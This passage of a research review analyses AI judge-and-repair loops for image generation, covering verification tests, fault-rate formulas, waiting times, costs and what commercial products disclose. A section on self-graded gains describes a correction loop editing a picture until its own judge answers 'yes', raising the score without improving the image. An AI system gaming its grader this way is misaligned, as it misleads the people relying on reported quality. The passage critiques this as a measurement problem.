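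Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Believing*, describe a stricter test called cycle verification. After a revised prompt produces a new picture, a judge looks at the original prompt and both pictures and answers three questions:

- Did the revision fix the error?
- Does the new picture keep everything the user asked for?
- Is it free of new errors?

The revision has to pass all three questions. About 55 to 65 percent of the candidate prompts produced a clear error at first, and 35 to 45 percent of all candidates ended with a verified correction, so roughly a third of the attempted corrections must have failed at least one question.

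Liu and colleagues use this test to select training examples for a prompt-rewriting model, not to check pictures for users, but it would fit easily into a repair loop. A fixed rubric already largely covers the second question. The third also covers errors that no rubric item mentions, such as a wristwatch that appeared during the edit.

### Gains graded by the judge that guided the repair

FAGER's improvement from 74.6 to 81.2 is measured by its own score. The same judge, using the same rubric, found the errors, wrote the edit instructions and graded the result. If the judge misreads something in the picture, the editor may change the picture until the judge answers "yes". A false rubric item has the same effect, as with the gilded torch in the earlier example.

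A correction loop can raise the judge's score without improving the image. Suppose two images are equally good and their scores differ only by chance. If the loop keeps the higher-scoring image and reports that same score, the reported score will rise by about 0.56 standard deviations on average.

Studies differ a lot in how well they guard against this.

| Loop | Judge that guided it | Grader | Result |
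|---|---|---|---|
| FAGER, history | Qwen3-VL-8B | The same | 74.6 to 81.2 |
| CRAFT with FLUX-Dev | GPT-5-nano | The same | 77% to 87% "yes" answers |
| Maestro, against the original prompt | Gemini 1.5 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.77 to 0.88 |
| T-GUI, long prompts | BAGEL | GPT-4o, plus software for text | 66.5 to 71.1 |
| ImageRSI, after the first picture | Its own judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.4% to 65.7% |

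The scores come from different tests, so their sizes aren't comparable.

Lim and colleagues also report that CLIPScore fell only from 30.9 to 30.8 across all five datasets. This suggests that the edits didn't badly damage the images, but CLIPScore is too crude to confirm that the images became more accurate. Their human raters compared real images with unrepaired ones, so no person has confirmed the gain in historical accuracy.

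Maestro's grader is a newer model from the same family as its judge, so the two are only partly independent. But Wan and colleagues repeated the test with other graders, and three people who compared Maestro with the strongest competing method mostly agreed with the automatic preferences.

ImageRSI keeps grading most separate from correction, since the grader's verdict on a test request never reaches the loop. But the advice in its library came from the same grader's verdicts on other requests, so the system may have learned some of Gemini's preferences along with general lessons. A better test for historical pictures would use a second rubric, written from different sources and answered by people who know the period.

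### What the judge's errors do to the result

A simple calculation shows how a judge's mistakes affect the pictures users receive. Suppose the system generates pictures independently until the judge accepts one. Let *p* be the share of generated pictures that are faulty, *c* the judge's catch rate and *f* its false rejection rate.

The judge accepts a picture in two cases. Either the picture is faulty and the judge misses the fault, which has probability *p*(1 − *c*), or the picture is correct and the judge doesn't reject it by mistake, which has probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*). The chance of acceptance on each attempt is the sum:

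a = p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)

The loop delivers the first picture that the judge accepts, so the results are:

delivered fault rate = p(1 − c) / a

expected number of images = 1 / a

The example rates in the table come from AnachroBench, the test with modern objects in old photographs. Judge A has GPT-4o's rates (*c* = 0.738, *f* = 0.004), and judge B has Claude Sonnet 4.5's (*c* = 0.807, *f* = 0.157).

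| Faulty before the check | Judge | Faulty after the check | Images per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | A | 8.1% | 1.23 |
| 25% | B | 7.1% | 1.47 |
| 90% | A | 70% | 2.98 |
| 90% | B | 67% | 3.88 |

These rates apply only to pictures in which the judge recognized the inserted object, so the real results would be worse. If judge A overlooked the object in 14 percent of faulty pictures and accepted all of those pictures, its rate would rise from 8.1 percent to about 11 percent.

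When the generator is wrong a quarter of the time, judge B lets through slightly fewer faulty images than judge A but requires about 20 percent more images. Judge B also rejects more correct images. This mostly wastes time if the system regenerates rejected images, but if it edits them instead, it can spoil a correct one.

Results from ImageRSI suggest that the choice of judge matters just as much in practice. Han and colleagues ran the full system with the same generator but different internal judges, and measured the share of requests in a difficult benchmark that it fully satisfied. The system satisfied 24.2 percent with Qwen3.6-Plus as the judge, barely more than the 22.4 percent the generator satisfied alone. It satisfied 44.2 percent with GPT-6-Astra and 48.2 percent with a smaller model trained specifically for judging.

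### Why loops struggle with the hardest prompts

The table above has a discouraging pattern. Judge A removes about two thirds of the faults when the generator is wrong 25 percent of the time, but less than a quarter of them when it is wrong 90 percent of the time. Writing the formula in terms of odds makes the reason clearer:

odds of a fault after the check = odds before × (1 − c) / (1 − f)

For judge A, the last factor is about 0.26 regardless of the generator. If the odds that a picture is wrong start at 1 to 3, they fall to roughly 1 to 11, which is a decent result. If they start at 9 to 1, they fall only to 2.4 to 1, so most of the delivered pictures are still wrong. In that case, the generator makes so few correct pictures that the wrong ones the judge passes outnumber them.

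If 90 percent of images are faulty and the system generates at most three per request, judge A rejects all three for about 29 percent of requests, and the fallback picture the user then gets is nearly always faulty. Overall, the user gets a correct picture about 21 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent with no check. The system can add a warning to the fallback pictures, but not to the faulty pictures that the judge accepted, because nothing marks them as faulty.

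CRAFT's results don't contradict this, even though weaker generators gained more from CRAFT. FLUX-Dev's share of "yes" answers rose by 10 percentage points, and the stronger FLUX-2 Pro's rose by 4.5. But FLUX-Dev had more errors to fix, and the share of "no" answers fell by roughly 40 percent for both. Neither generator was close to failing every time, and CRAFT gave them revised prompts instead of just having them redraw.

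The assumption of independent attempts is also too optimistic. If a generator has learned that the Statue of Liberty is green, it will probably draw it green again. In the ImageRSI experiment, 53.4 percent of first pictures were fully correct. With independent attempts and a perfect judge, one more try would have raised this to 78 percent, but the actual figure was 55.0 percent. The imperfect judge accounts for some of the shortfall, but the same requests probably kept failing.

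The way Wan and colleagues chose their test prompts suggests the same thing. They generated eight images for each prompt and kept only prompts for which none got a perfect score. If every prompt had the same 25 percent chance of failure, only about one in 65,000 would fail eight times in a row.

When a generator keeps failing on the same prompts, extra attempts are risky as well as wasteful. In an extreme case, the generator always gets 75 percent of prompts right and always gets the other 25 percent wrong, so the average fault rate is still 25 percent. With one attempt per prompt, 8.1 percent of the pictures that judge A accepts are faulty, as before. With up to three attempts, the figure rises to about 17 percent, because each new faulty picture gives the judge another chance to miss the error. With no limit, it reaches 25 percent, the same as with no check.

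Real generators fall somewhere between this case and full independence. The judge's knowledge prior can also make it miss the same error in every attempt, and the loop would then stop at the first image.

The solution is to give the generator new information, which probably explains why targeted feedback with fixed requirements did much better than retrying the same prompt. But Liu and colleagues point out that rewriting the prompt can't supply a concept the generator never learned, or make it draw exactly 15 identical objects if it lacks that ability.

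Supplying facts before the first image is generated may help more than supplying them after a failed check. Bian and colleagues added the parts of RS-Gen one at a time and measured the result on a benchmark of world knowledge, scored from 0 to 1. Searching and reasoning before generating the image raised the overall score by 0.209, and adding the checking and correction loop raised it by another 0.029. On questions about time, the gains were 0.225 and 0.008, respectively.

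The comparison puts the loop at a slight disadvantage because it came last and had fewer errors left to fix. Even so, search removed about half of the remaining shortfall, and the loop only about 14 percent. If two pictures in a row fail on the same item, a third attempt with the same information is probably not worthwhile. The system would do better to search for a reference picture of that item, or to stop and show the user the best attempt with a warning.

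## Time and money costs of checking

Every user has to wait for the check, even when the first image is accurate. Most of the extra money usually goes to generating new images after a rejection, because having a model check an image tends to be cheaper than generating one.

### How long the user waits

The system writes the rubric once, then generates and judges pictures until the judge accepts one. If *a* is the chance of acceptance in each round, the average wait is:

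expected time = rubric time + (generation time + judging time) / a

If writing the rubric takes 5 seconds, generating a picture 10 and judging it 3, an unchecked picture takes 10 seconds and a checked one takes 18 when the judge accepts the first picture. In the previous section's example, where a quarter of the generator's pictures were faulty, judge A accepted about 81 percent of pictures and judge B about 68 percent. With these times, the average wait would be 21 seconds with judge A and 24 with judge B.

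Some users wait much longer than average. The chance that the judge rejects the first two pictures is (1 − a)², or about 3.5 percent with judge A and 10 percent with judge B. Those requests need at least a third round and take at least 44 seconds. If 90 percent of the generator's pictures are faulty, judge A accepts only about a third of its pictures, and the average wait rises to 44 seconds. A limit of three pictures per request would cap the wait at 44 seconds, but more users would get a picture with a warning.

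The rubric depends only on the prompt, so the system can write it while the generator is drawing. This would cut the average wait with judge A from 21 seconds to 16, but the generator couldn't use the rubric's facts for its first picture. In the RS-Gen experiment, searching for facts before drawing helped much more than correcting the picture afterwards, so the extra 5 seconds may be worthwhile.

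Long rubrics also slow the loop. Suppose a judge wrongly answers "no" to 2 percent of questions, independently, and any "no" triggers another round. It would reject 18 percent of accurate pictures with a ten-question rubric and 33 percent with a twenty-question one. CRAFT, the prompt-revising loop by Kovalev and colleagues, stops early only if every answer is "yes", and it always asks whether the picture looks natural and free of glitches. A historically accurate street scene could therefore go through another round because of a warped carriage wheel.

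### Published times and prices

Kovalev and colleagues report an average of about 30 seconds per round, without separating generation from judging. They found that three rounds, which would take about 90 seconds, were usually enough for strong results. They measured about 60 seconds for a single image from Hunyuan Image 3.0, a more expensive generator.

Commercial generators are getting faster, which makes the check a larger part of the wait. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), the company's Flare model can produce a low-quality picture in as little as 6 seconds. If generation took 6 seconds instead of 10 and the other assumptions stayed the same, judge A would raise the average time from 6 seconds to 16.

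Other papers state their loops' budgets as numbers of calls. Maestro, by Wan and colleagues, generates up to eight images per request. At the assumed speeds, generating and judging eight images one after another would take nearly two minutes. ImageRSI, by Han and colleagues, generates at most three images and allows up to four rounds of searching. ImageRSI reports no times or prices.

CRAFT has the most detailed prices. The table covers pictures of 2048 × 2048 pixels and assumes two rounds for every request.

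| Generator | One picture | Two rounds with CRAFT | Share spent on checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX-Schnell | $0.013 | $0.029 | 8.3% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | $0.021 | $0.044 | 5.5% |
| FLUX-2 Pro | $0.075 | $0.152 | 1.6% |
| FLUX-Dev | $0.105 | $0.212 | 1.1% |

Kovalev and colleagues call the added cost negligible. That is fair for the checking, which costs about 0.12 cents per picture, but generating a second picture doubles the cost. If generation stopped as soon as the judge accepted a picture, FLUX-Dev would cost about 13 cents instead of 21, based on judge A's average of 1.23 pictures per request.

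Checking historical images would also cost more than CRAFT's checks do. CRAFT generates its questions from the prompt alone, so it has no search costs, and its judge is GPT-5-nano, a small, cheap model.

In 2024, Ströbel and colleagues paid $48.06 to generate their 600 Roman pictures with DALL-E 3, or about 8 cents each. They paid another $7.69, or about 1.3 cents per picture, to have a larger judge, GPT-4o, answer questions about them. Checking a picture this way cost roughly ten times CRAFT's price per check, and as much as generating a picture with FLUX-Schnell.

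Human judges cost far more than either model. The 21 history students in that study received $30 book vouchers for about an afternoon's work and together made 2,137 comparisons and ratings. If each student got one voucher, each judgment cost about 29 cents. A company could afford this for a test set, but probably not for every picture.

### Whether the money is better spent on a better generator

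Kovalev and colleagues argue for using the loop rather than buying a better generator. They point out that Z-Image-Turbo with CRAFT costs about 4 cents per request, while one picture from Hunyuan Image 3.0 costs 42 cents. They say the cheaper combination often matches or beats Hunyuan, but they support this with example pictures and give no scores for Hunyuan.

Han and colleagues have better evidence that a repair loop can make up for a weak generator. On MindBench, a set of 500 requests that require world knowledge or reasoning, Google's Nano Banana Pro fully satisfied 42.0 percent of the requests on its own, while the weaker Qwen-Image-2.0 satisfied 48.2 percent with their loop, ImageRSI. In FAGER's history results, however, Nano Banana Pro without repair scored higher than FLUX.1-dev with repair. ImageRSI also searches for facts and draws on a library of advice, whereas FAGER ran a single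 round of repair, so a loop may need more than a judge and an editor to make up for a weak generator.

Suppose a picture costs 10.5 cents, as with FLUX-Dev, and a check costs 1.3 cents, as with GPT-4o in 2024. Judge A's error rates also come from GPT-4o, so they fit this price. If 25 percent of the generator's pictures are faulty, the loop reduces that share to 8 percent and adds 4 cents and 11 seconds to each request. Avoiding one faulty picture therefore takes about 24 cents and 65 seconds of waiting.

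If only 5 percent of pictures are faulty, avoiding each faulty one costs about 49 cents and adds nearly four minutes of waiting, mostly for people whose first picture was fine. A check is therefore much better value on prompts that the generator often gets wrong. The money and time estimates would both be higher if they included writing the rubric.

### Ways to reduce the cost

The most obvious way to save time and money is to check only prompts with historical or other factual content. OpenAI reports that people create 4 billion images a week with its products. Checking each image once at CRAFT's price would cost about $4.8 million a week, not counting repairs, although a company running its own models would probably pay less. If one prompt in ten needed a check, the average added wait across all users would fall from 11 seconds to about one second.

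A system may fail to recognize that a prompt is historical. "My great-grandparents' wedding" contains no date or famous name, but a digital wristwatch in the image would still be wrong. These misses add to the judge's own. If the system recognizes 90 percent of historical prompts and the judge catches 74 percent of the errors in the resulting images, together they catch about 67 percent of the errors.

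Asking coarse questions first, as FAGER does, saves less than it seems to, because every picture that passes the first stage needs a second call to the judge. If the generator usually gets the main subject right, asking everything at once is probably quicker. Asking coarse questions first also makes some of the judge's mistakes more serious. For example, if the judge fails to recognize a statue seen from behind, FAGER discards the whole picture.

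Reusing rubrics saves time when many people ask for the same thing. CRAFT and Maestro already write their questions once per request and reuse them in every round. A system could also store the rubric for "the signers of the Declaration of Independence" and reuse it when another user asks for the same subject, which would save the 5 seconds. It would then be worth paying a historian to review that rubric, since the cost would be spread over many pictures.

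A false item in a stored rubric would affect every user who received that rubric. Matching prompts by similar wording is also dangerous, because "the Statue of Liberty in 1890" and "the Statue of Liberty in 1990" differ by one digit but the statue should be a different colour in each. It would be safer to match the subject, date and place separately, and to write a new rubric if any of them differs.

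Entries in ImageRSI's library of prompt-writing advice can record both when to use the advice and when not to. Before adding an entry, the system compares pictures made with and without the advice in at least five trials, and rejects the entry if the advice makes the picture clearly worse in any of them. Han and colleagues kept 527 entries. A developer could test stored rubrics in a similar way, but generating the test pictures would also cost money.

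A small judge could also check every picture and send doubtful cases to a large one. If the small judge takes 1 second, the large one takes 3, and 20 percent of pictures are sent on, the average judging time falls from 3 seconds to 1.6. That hardly matters next to 10 seconds of generation, but the saving in money could matter more if the large judge costs about as much as the picture.

Passing on doubtful cases only works if the small judge is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. In the leg-counting tests, models usually gave the expected number and seldom a random one, and a judge that reports four legs with high confidence will not pass the image on. ImageRSI's trained judge doesn't report its confidence, so the system fills in a constant value. A developer who wanted to pass on doubtful cases would need another signal, such as disagreement between the answers to two differently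 worded questions.

Training the small judge may remove the need for a large one. Han and colleagues assembled about 2,000 requests to train the 27-billion-parameter judge that outperformed GPT-6-Astra in the previous section. The training raised the share of MindBench requests their system satisfied from 38.6 to 48.2 percent. However, they based many of the training requests on MindBench's categories, which may have given the trained judge an advantage on that benchmark. Its lead over GPT-6-Astra was 20 requests out of 500, and the test wasn't mainly about history.

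Generating and judging several pictures in parallel shortens the wait but costs more. With three candidates and judge A, about 99 percent of requests would have an accepted picture after 18 seconds if the candidates' errors were independent. The user would pay for three pictures instead of an average of 1.23. In practice, though, candidates often share errors, and pictures generated in parallel can't benefit from feedback on each other's mistakes.

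It costs less to run only the judge in parallel, as Maestro does for its repeated comparisons. These comparisons still add to the total cost, but they add very little time.

Editing a failed image doesn't necessarily save time or money over regenerating it. Kovalev and colleagues report that a round of editing and a round of regeneration both take 30 seconds on average. Editing also requires sending the old image to the model, and OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.5 Flare* page lists a charge for input as well as output. Editing therefore saves time or money only if it takes fewer rounds, which it won't if edits often fail.

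### What commercial products check

Engadget's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is better at rendering non-Latin text* explains that the model's web search and self-checking depend on its reasoning abilities. At launch in April 2026, OpenAI offered the instant version to everyone but limited the reasoning version (thinking mode) to Plus, Pro and Business subscribers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Images 2.0, Bringing Reasoning to AI Image Creation*. The extra cost of thinking mode may be one reason for that limit.

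Users have since described what looks like a repair loop. In *Introducing GPT Images 2.5 in the API and ChatGPT*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, one user reported that ChatGPT with reasoning showed a picture labelled "preview" and then replaced it with an edited version, but did not see this in instant mode. Another comment described ChatGPT removing unwanted text from a picture. These reports are anecdotal and concern deviations from the prompt, not historical errors.

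The first user also complained that an edit had made the picture worse and that the original had disappeared. A product could keep both versions available, which would also protect users when a judge rejects an accurate picture.

OpenAI already runs the separate safety monitor described earlier on finished pictures in a very large product, so a second check for factual errors should be technically feasible. OpenAI found that the monitor caught 87 percent of violating images in instant mode but only 77 percent in thinking mode. Thinking mode produced far fewer violating images, and the remaining ones may have been harder to recognize.

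OpenAI's system cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5 report no test of historical accuracy. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) gives results for categories such as sexual content, hate, extremism and self-harm. Unsafe images were shown for 1.09 percent of test prompts with the Sunburst model and 1.64 percent with Images 2.0, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

The company grades factual content when it measures how dangerous its models are. For the 2.5 card, it had the models generate images containing written answers to biology and cybersecurity questions, then graded the final answers. It could use a similar method for historical pictures, although a street scene is harder to grade than a written answer.

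OpenAI's index page *Deployment safety* describes the system card for version 2.6 as covering capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and image provenance. That summary doesn't mention historical accuracy, but it is too short to rule out a test of it. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) claims more accurate content in images that include real-world information, but gives no figures.

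Google's main rival to ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026 was Nano Banana 2 (Gemini 3.1 Flash Image), according to Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2*. It is unclear whether that model or any successor checks its finished pictures against facts. An outside loop can still help at least one of Google's models. In the MindBench test by Han and colleagues, ImageRSI raised Nano Banana Pro's share of satisfied requests from 42.0 to 52.6 percent, though some of that gain probably came from searching and prompt-writing advice.

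OpenAI's cards for 2.0 and 2.5 leave out most of what a customer would need to judge the self-checking. They don't explain whether thinking mode lists facts before checking, which sources it relies on, or how often it changes a picture. They also don't give a catch rate or false rejection rate for factual errors, or the time that checking adds. A customer could measure some of this by running the same historical prompts with and without thinking mode, timing them, and asking someone who knows the period to check the pictures for errors without knowing which mode produced them.
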